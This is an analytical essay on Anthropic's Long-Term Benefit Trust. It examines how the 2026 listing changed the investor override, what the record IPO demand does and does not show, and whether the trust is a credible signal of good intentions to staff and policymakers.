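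The paper confidently claims that the override makes a breakdown at Anthropic much less likely, but Anthropic's record can't yet support this. Ben & Jerry's arrangement lasted about 21 years before its public crisis, and OpenAI's lasted between four and five. Together they had two breakdowns in roughly 26 years, or one every 13 years. At that rate, a company would have about a 79% chance of getting through any three years without one. Anthropic's first three years without a breakdown would therefore be unremarkable even if it had no override.

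Fried and Reiter list other possible explanations for the calm, including the people in charge and the trustees' not sitting on Anthropic's board, but say they do not know which is correct. Fried told Gioino that others might copy the structure if it worked for 10 or 15 years, which is a more realistic test.

The paper describes the majority required for the override as unspecified, although Stein-Perlman had published the charter's figures in 2024. Investors usually needed the founders' help to reach that majority, and Amazon and Google had no votes. The override offered little to the investors with the most to lose, so either something else reassured them or they had not looked at it closely.

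### The kill switch after the listing

Fried and Reiter finished their paper in May 2026, six months before the listing. They recognized that the founders, who each owned a little under 2% of the company, might be able to block an override if they were willing to give up some profit. They expected further share sales and a public offering to dilute these stakes and leave the founders less able to block one.

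The listing gave the founders a majority of the general vote that share sales cannot dilute, and on Zvi's reading an override now depends on them and the employees. Gioino's headline about a mission that "Wall Street can veto" was a fair summary of the paper in June, but it no longer described the company by November.

Fried and Reiter use "investors" to mean people who buy stock mainly for financial returns, and call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no way to remove them. By these definitions, Anthropic's founders are not investors, so the company has moved from the type of structure that Fried and Reiter cautiously defended to the type they warned investors about.

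Investors still have some indirect protection. The founders own about 10% of Anthropic and would lose billions of dollars if the trustees ruined it, so they would have good reason to seek an override. But this does not protect investors if the founders and trustees agree to sacrifice profit.

The change also means that any trustees who back off to avoid removal must now worry about the founders and employees, not the investors. Outside stockholders can no longer threaten an override to pressure trustees into approving a reckless launch, but management, which plans the launches, may be able to.

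### What the offering showed

Some observers had expected Anthropic's unusual governance to put off investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's status as a public benefit corporation "could cause some investors to discount the stock". PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) gave Anthropic 8.0 for "governance optionality" and expected the prospectus to move the score to between 5.5 and 8.5, which left much more room for it to fall than to rise. Its open questions included whether the founders would get control and whether the trust would keep its status, both of which happened.

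The shares sold easily in November. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reported that the price was above the target range and that investors had asked for several times the shares on offer. Financial Express' *Anthropic's blockbuster IPO* put demand at six to seven times supply.

| | Before pricing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Price per share | Target range of $70 to $78 | $83 |
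| Shares sold | 825 million planned | About 980 million |
| Money raised | Record of $75 billion, set by SpaceX | $81.3 billion |
| Company's value, including shares not yet issued | About $2 trillion discussed in early October | About $1.5 trillion |

Private purchases by Nvidia, Google and other technology companies brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. The shares closed their first day of trading at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

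The structure did not prevent a record offering, even though public investors got almost no say over the company. But the trust could still have lowered the price investors were willing to pay. Suppose they would pay $90 for a share in Anthropic, but $100 if it had no trust. An offering at $83 would attract plenty of buyers either way, so its success would not reveal the $10 difference. There is also no otherwise identical company without the trust to use as a comparison.

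The ratio of orders to shares can also overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. If everyone who wanted 1,000 shares asked for 7,000, demand would appear to be seven times the supply even if the company had enough shares to give every buyer the 1,000 they wanted.

Buyers had many reasons to want the stock that were unrelated to the trust. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 47% in a single quarter, and The Business Times called the company the first major developer of frontier models to go public. TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026) attributed the price to Wall Street's appetite for AI. The shares could also become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and index funds buy the stocks in their index regardless of how the companies are governed.

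Buyers who did think about the trust could hold opposite opinions of it and still place the same order. One might believe that the trustees would prevent a disaster that destroyed the company, and another that they would never do anything expensive. A third might dislike the trust but count on the founders to control it. Total demand doesn't show which of these reasons buyers had.

Like the high demand, the fall in estimates from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion is weak evidence on whether investors applied a governance discount. A critic could attribute the fall to the new share structure, because Anthropic published its prospectus between the two estimates. But chipmakers and cloud companies were also under pressure in those weeks over their valuations and the cost of AI infrastructure.

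The existing stockholders' choice is more informative, because they had an override and a reserved board seat to lose. They must have approved the new charter, which took both away from outside investors. In return they got shares that they could eventually sell on the Nasdaq, although The Tech Portal reported that most had to wait up to 180 days and the largest holders up to a year. An investor who can sell at any time has less need for a way to remove trustees whose decisions they dislike. The override may have mattered to investors mainly while the company was private and their shares were hard to sell. But they voted on the new structure as a whole, so some may have accepted the loss of the override only because they wanted the listing.

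## Is the trust a signal to staff and policymakers?

If the trust was a signal, Anthropic adopted it partly to persuade prospective staff and policymakers of its good intentions. Large investors could have their lawyers read the company's charter before they bought shares. A researcher choosing between job offers, or a senator's aide preparing for a hearing, was more likely to know only that Anthropic had given outsiders the power to elect most of its board. Whether that should have persuaded them depends on how much a less well-meaning company would have had to give up to do the same thing.

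### What makes a signal worth believing?

The economist Michael Spence, who developed the theory of signaling in the 1970s, used education as his example. A degree can be good evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students find it much harder to finish.

A used-car warranty works in a similar way. Suppose the owner of a sound car expects a one-year warranty to cost $200 in repairs, while the owner of a bad car expects it to cost $2,000. If buyers will pay $1,000 more for a car with a warranty, only the owner of the sound car gains by offering one, so buyers can take the warranty as a sign that the car is sound. But if both owners can polish their cars for $500, buyers learn nothing from shiny paint, because even an expensive signal is uninformative when it costs everyone the same.

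The trust could signal sincerity because a sincere company loses little when trustees stop a dangerous launch that it would have stopped anyway, while an insincere company loses the profit. Suppose an insincere company values launching a risky model immediately at $10 billion and the confidence of recruits and regulators at $1 billion. If there is a 20% chance that the trustees would stop the launch, the trust costs the company an expected $2 billion, so it is better off without one. If the chance is only 2%, the expected cost is $200 million, so the company gains by adopting one. In this example, a trust distinguishes the two kinds of company only if the chance that trustees would stop the launch is above 10%.

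An insincere company would look for trustees who were unlikely to object. Anthropic picked its own first trustees, which makes the trust a weaker signal of sincerity. But it picked Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher whom an insincere company would have had good reason to avoid. That choice was probably a stronger signal than the trust's existence. The signal weakened when he left in April 2024 and the trustees did not replace him with another safety researcher.

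### Weiss's account of what such structures are for

Gad Weiss, a legal scholar at New York University, thinks Anthropic chose its structure mainly to insulate decisions from the pressure to maximize profit. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), he says the same of OpenAI's former structure, which put a nonprofit in control and capped investors' profits. Most start-ups, he writes, choose a structure that will attract money and talent on good terms, but he counts the effect on fundraising and recruitment among the drawbacks of these two.

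His evidence for this purpose comes mostly from the two companies' announcements of their structures. He does not judge whether Anthropic's structure has succeeded, because two companies are too few to generalize from. The article is about whether such structures could work in theory, so he writes little about the founders' private motives.

Weiss had been more suspicious in a blog post about an earlier draft, *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute. He suggested that companies might use such structures as "PR instruments", to publicize a commitment to safety rather than enforce one. He offered no evidence for this, and the finished article does not repeat the claim.

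The article does explain why outsiders might infer too much from formal control. Weiss imagines a start-up run by someone who cares only about society's interests. Its product would do 5 units of good if released now, or 15 if the company first added a safety feature. An investor threatens to cut off the company's money unless it releases the product now. Releasing it without the feature is better for society than letting the company fail, so even this leader gives in, and the public gets 10 fewer units of good than it would have with the feature.

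If the product would instead do 5 units of harm without the feature and 5 units of good with it, the guardian lets the company fail. The public avoids the harm but also loses a product that could have been useful.

If Anthropic's trustees approve of a launch that worries safety researchers, an outsider cannot tell whether they judged it better than the alternatives or did not examine it carefully.

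### What did the trust cost Anthropic?

The founders gave up some control to the trust, but they may have given up less than it seems. Weiss explains that the founders of a typical start-up control the board at first, but investors gain seats with each funding round and may eventually hold a majority. Investors would therefore probably have received some of the seats that Anthropic gave to the trust. Under the charter in force before the listing, investors with preferred stock had only one reserved seat, and Dario and Daniela Amodei both stayed on the board.

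A founder who cared nothing about safety might have liked this arrangement if he wanted to keep investors from running the company. The trust's directors could dismiss him, but so could a board controlled by investors. The trust was therefore better evidence that the founders wanted to limit investors' power than that they wanted to limit their own. The listing further weakened the evidence of self-restraint, because the founders acquired 50.1% of the general vote.

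Weiss also expects founders to put less effort into a company if outsiders can replace them on debatable safety grounds. Anthropic's founders do not seem to have been discouraged. They may have trusted the trustees' judgment or not expected the trustees to use their powers.

The trust may have cost Anthropic money as well, because investors who get less control usually want a lower price. For example, a $450 million investment, the size of the company's May 2023 round, buys 9% of a company worth $5 billion. If the trust had reduced that value by a tenth, the same money would have bought 10%, and the existing owners would have given up another percentage point of the company. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether investors got such a discount.

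Anthropic was in a good position to avoid one. Weiss compares its early funding rounds with the median for American start-ups at the same stage:

| Round | Anthropic raised | Median round | Anthropic's multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A, 2021 | $124 million | $11 million | 11 |
| Series B, 2022 | $580 million | $23 million | 25 |
| Series C, 2023 | $450 million | $25 million | 18 |

Investors this eager may accept an unusual structure for the chance to invest. The trust would then have required little sacrifice from Anthropic, but an insincere company with equally admired founders could have set one up just as easily.

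An insincere company might even give up less, because it could privately assure investors that the trustees would never get in their way. Weiss thinks a start-up that "merely gestures at alignment" may keep much of the reputational benefit and avoid many of the drawbacks. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out at Anthropic while the trust agreement remains unpublished, although the voting rules in the old charter were stricter than critics had feared.

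Of the trust's drawbacks for Anthropic, lost speed is the least visible. Anthropic has not named a launch that the trustees delayed, so the known loss is mainly the time spent designing the trust and finding trustees. A sincere company and an insincere one would spend about the same on lawyers. They would differ mainly in their risk of a later dispute with the trustees over something profitable.

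### More expensive promises

The clothing company Patagonia made a commitment that would be harder to fake than Anthropic's. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital firm Variant, describes how Patagonia's owners put all the voting stock, 2% of the equity, in a purpose trust and gave the other 98% to a nonprofit that pays for climate work. They gave up the profits as well as the votes, which someone who only wanted to look generous would be unlikely to do. Anthropic's founders and investors kept nearly all the economic value of their shares when they gave the trust its board seats.

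Patagonia is not an entirely fair comparison, because its founder had never taken outside money. Anthropic needed billions of dollars from investors who expected a return, so it could hardly have given away their shares.

Variant also suggests two easier improvements. A company could write a measurable mission into its charter, such as a promise to release its most advanced models only after they passed a named safety evaluation. It could also give an independent body the power to block a release once the danger reached a stated level. Either commitment would be riskier for an insincere company than a general promise to benefit humanity, because outsiders could see when the company had broken it. A sincere company might still refuse, since an evaluation that makes sense today could be useless in three years.

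Lacking a trust is also only weak evidence that a company's founders have bad intentions. Weiss points out that well-meaning outsiders may understand a new technology less well than its inventors do, and might block a safe product because they do not trust the founders' assurances. A founder who took safety seriously could reasonably decide against a trust because of this risk.

### Did the trust attract staff?

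The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* notes that AI companies rely unusually heavily on scarce talent, which gives them good reason to care what researchers think of them. But employees who own stock also have a reason to want profit, so a trust that promised to put safety first might attract a researcher whose shares would be worth more if the trust never put safety ahead of profit.

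Variant argues that AI companies adopt the public benefit form to appeal to regulators and talent. Its evidence about talent is the case of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

Leike's move shows that at least one prominent safety researcher preferred Anthropic, but neither Variant nor TIME quotes him giving the trust, or even the public benefit form, as a reason. He may have wanted to work with particular colleagues or to have more computing power for his research. The trust is also unlikely to have been his main reason because he announced his move on 28 May, one day before Anthropic announced the first director elected by the trust.

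Eric Ries, who wrote *The Lean Startup*, has reportedly made a much stronger claim. According to Podcast Digest's *Anthropic added $14B of ARR in April* (2026), he argued in a podcast interview that talented people flocked to Dario Amodei because of the trust. The podcast's own page on Lenny's Newsletter is more restrained, and says the episode will explain why companies like Anthropic "reap major benefits" from protecting their missions through governance. Ries has said that he helped create the trust, so he knows more about it than most commentators but also has an interest in its reputation.

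The claim as reported is too strong. All seven co-founders had left OpenAI before the trust existed, and Anthropic hired its early staff before Vox described the plan publicly in July 2023. Some recruits may have heard about the earlier committee, but it had not elected anyone. The trust could have helped with later hiring, although by then Anthropic could also attract people with a successful product and increasingly valuable stock.

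Stock matters because start-ups often pay lower salaries and offer employees a share of any future success. Weiss warns that a company that limits that share may lose recruits to competitors. His warning applies to OpenAI's old profit caps but not to Anthropic's trust, which did not limit employees' potential gains. Researchers could join a company with a public mission and still have a chance to become rich, so successful recruiting does not show whether the mission or the money persuaded them.

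More useful evidence would come from people who turned down a better offer elsewhere and said they did so because of the trust. Resignations would also be informative, because employees don't have to rely on a public signal. They can see how managers behave when a safety test causes a delay. If several people who had joined because of the trust left and said that it never did anything, future recruits should take that more seriously than any announcement.

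The new charter may have made the signal to staff somewhat stronger. On Zvi's reading, the founders need employees' votes to overrule the trust. If the founders secretly planned to abandon the mission, they would be taking a risk by giving that vote mainly to employees who had pledged their stock to charity. Being their employer reduces the founders' risk, but a company that wanted only to impress recruits could have given employees no vote.

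### Two announcements on one day

Anthropic published its explanation of the trust on 19 September 2023, the same day as its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the company would handle dangerous models. A forum post, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, presented both. The British government's AI Safety Summit was about six weeks away, so officials in several countries were paying unusual attention to AI companies' promises.

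Anthropic announced its safety rules and its governance structure on the same date, which suggests that it wanted people to consider them together. That is sensible whether or not it was trying to impress anyone, because a safety policy is more credible if the people who oversee it do not profit from ignoring it.

But the date is poor evidence of why Anthropic created the trust, which it had been planning since 2021. People could cite the summit to argue that the trust was meant for regulators, or the Amazon deal, announced six days after that date, to argue that it was meant for investors.

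Dario Amodei's 2022 remark about the public benefit form as a "signal" is better evidence because it came from a founder. But a founder can value a structure as a signal without adopting it for that reason. The commentators who attribute a signaling motive to AI companies offer less evidence. Weiss's blog post raises the possibility in a sentence, and Variant infers a motive from the audiences the structure would appeal to.

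### What should policymakers conclude from it?

A company might want to impress policymakers to avoid stricter rules. Weiss cites work by the legal scholar Alanna Potter on why technology companies are unusually likely to choose the public benefit form. The suggested reasons include its appeal to younger employees and customers, and the hope that self-regulation will prevent unwelcome laws. These reasons apply to the industry as a whole, and the public benefit form is much easier to adopt than the trust.

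Public benefit corporation status is also easy to abandon. According to Variant, Elon Musk's xAI adopted it in 2023 and had dropped it by May 2024. Variant also cites a study of the 19 public benefit corporations traded on American markets, which found that only four required more than an ordinary majority to weaken their stated mission. Policymakers should therefore give the label alone very little weight. Anthropic's trust deserves more, because both the old and the new charters made it harder to undo.

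The government can hold Anthropic to its mission only politically, for example if a legislator embarrasses the company by reading the mission aloud at a hearing. Variant thinks the public benefit form makes a company's mission "something the government can hold it to", but also notes that no court has ever held a company to its public benefit mission. Officials have no right to enforce the trust's purpose either.

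OpenAI's restructuring shows that stronger public oversight can change a company's plans. In April 2025 a group that included three Nobel laureates asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to end its nonprofit's control. The following month OpenAI agreed to let the nonprofit keep some control, and in October the attorneys general indicated that they would not object to the revised plan. Public criticism and a lawsuit by Musk also put pressure on the company, so the change may not be due to the officials alone.

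The episode suggests that a promise becomes harder to withdraw once prominent people rely on it. If Anthropic tried to abolish the trust, it could expect a similar protest. But the attorneys general had authority over OpenAI because it had begun as a charity. Anthropic did not begin as one, so the protesters would have much less legal help, and the company might decide to accept a few weeks of bad publicity.

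Weiss advises regulators not to assume that a company with such a structure serves the public better than one without it. Weiss suggests they ask who supplies the company's money, computing power and key staff, because those suppliers may have more influence than the guardians. For Anthropic, this would mean asking about its contracts with Google and Amazon as well as its trustees.

### Toner and McCauley's objection

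Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, former OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, warned in an Economist article quoted by TIME that self-regulation would be unenforceable under profit pressure. They applauded companies' genuine efforts to develop AI responsibly but concluded that governments must play an active role.

They had seen their own decision overturned within five days, so their warning deserves attention. One defeat does not prove that every company's safeguards will fail, and Anthropic's trustees have different powers from those OpenAI's directors had. But the objection is still a serious problem for the trust as a signal to policymakers. Even if the founders are sincere, the trust may persuade a lawmaker that there is less need for a law, and the public would then be worse off if the trust later failed.

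Anthropic can reply that it has also asked for outside limits. In June 2026, according to Variant, it called for a global means to "slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. A company that had created the trust to keep governments from regulating it would be unlikely to say this.

Variant was skeptical because Anthropic was then the most valuable AI company and was preparing to go public. A coordinated slowdown would have kept competitors from catching up while it was ahead. A general call for restraint also requires little sacrifice from a company until a government acts on it. Anthropic's response to a specific law would be more informative, particularly if that law hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

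Anthropic's support for outside limits answers the suspicion that it wants the trust to replace regulation. It does not answer the prediction that the trust will fail under pressure, and may even strengthen that prediction somewhat, since a company that was sure its trustees could restrain it would have less need of a government's help. But even trustees who could stop Anthropic would have no power over its competitors, so a sincere company would still have good reason to want rules that apply to everyone.
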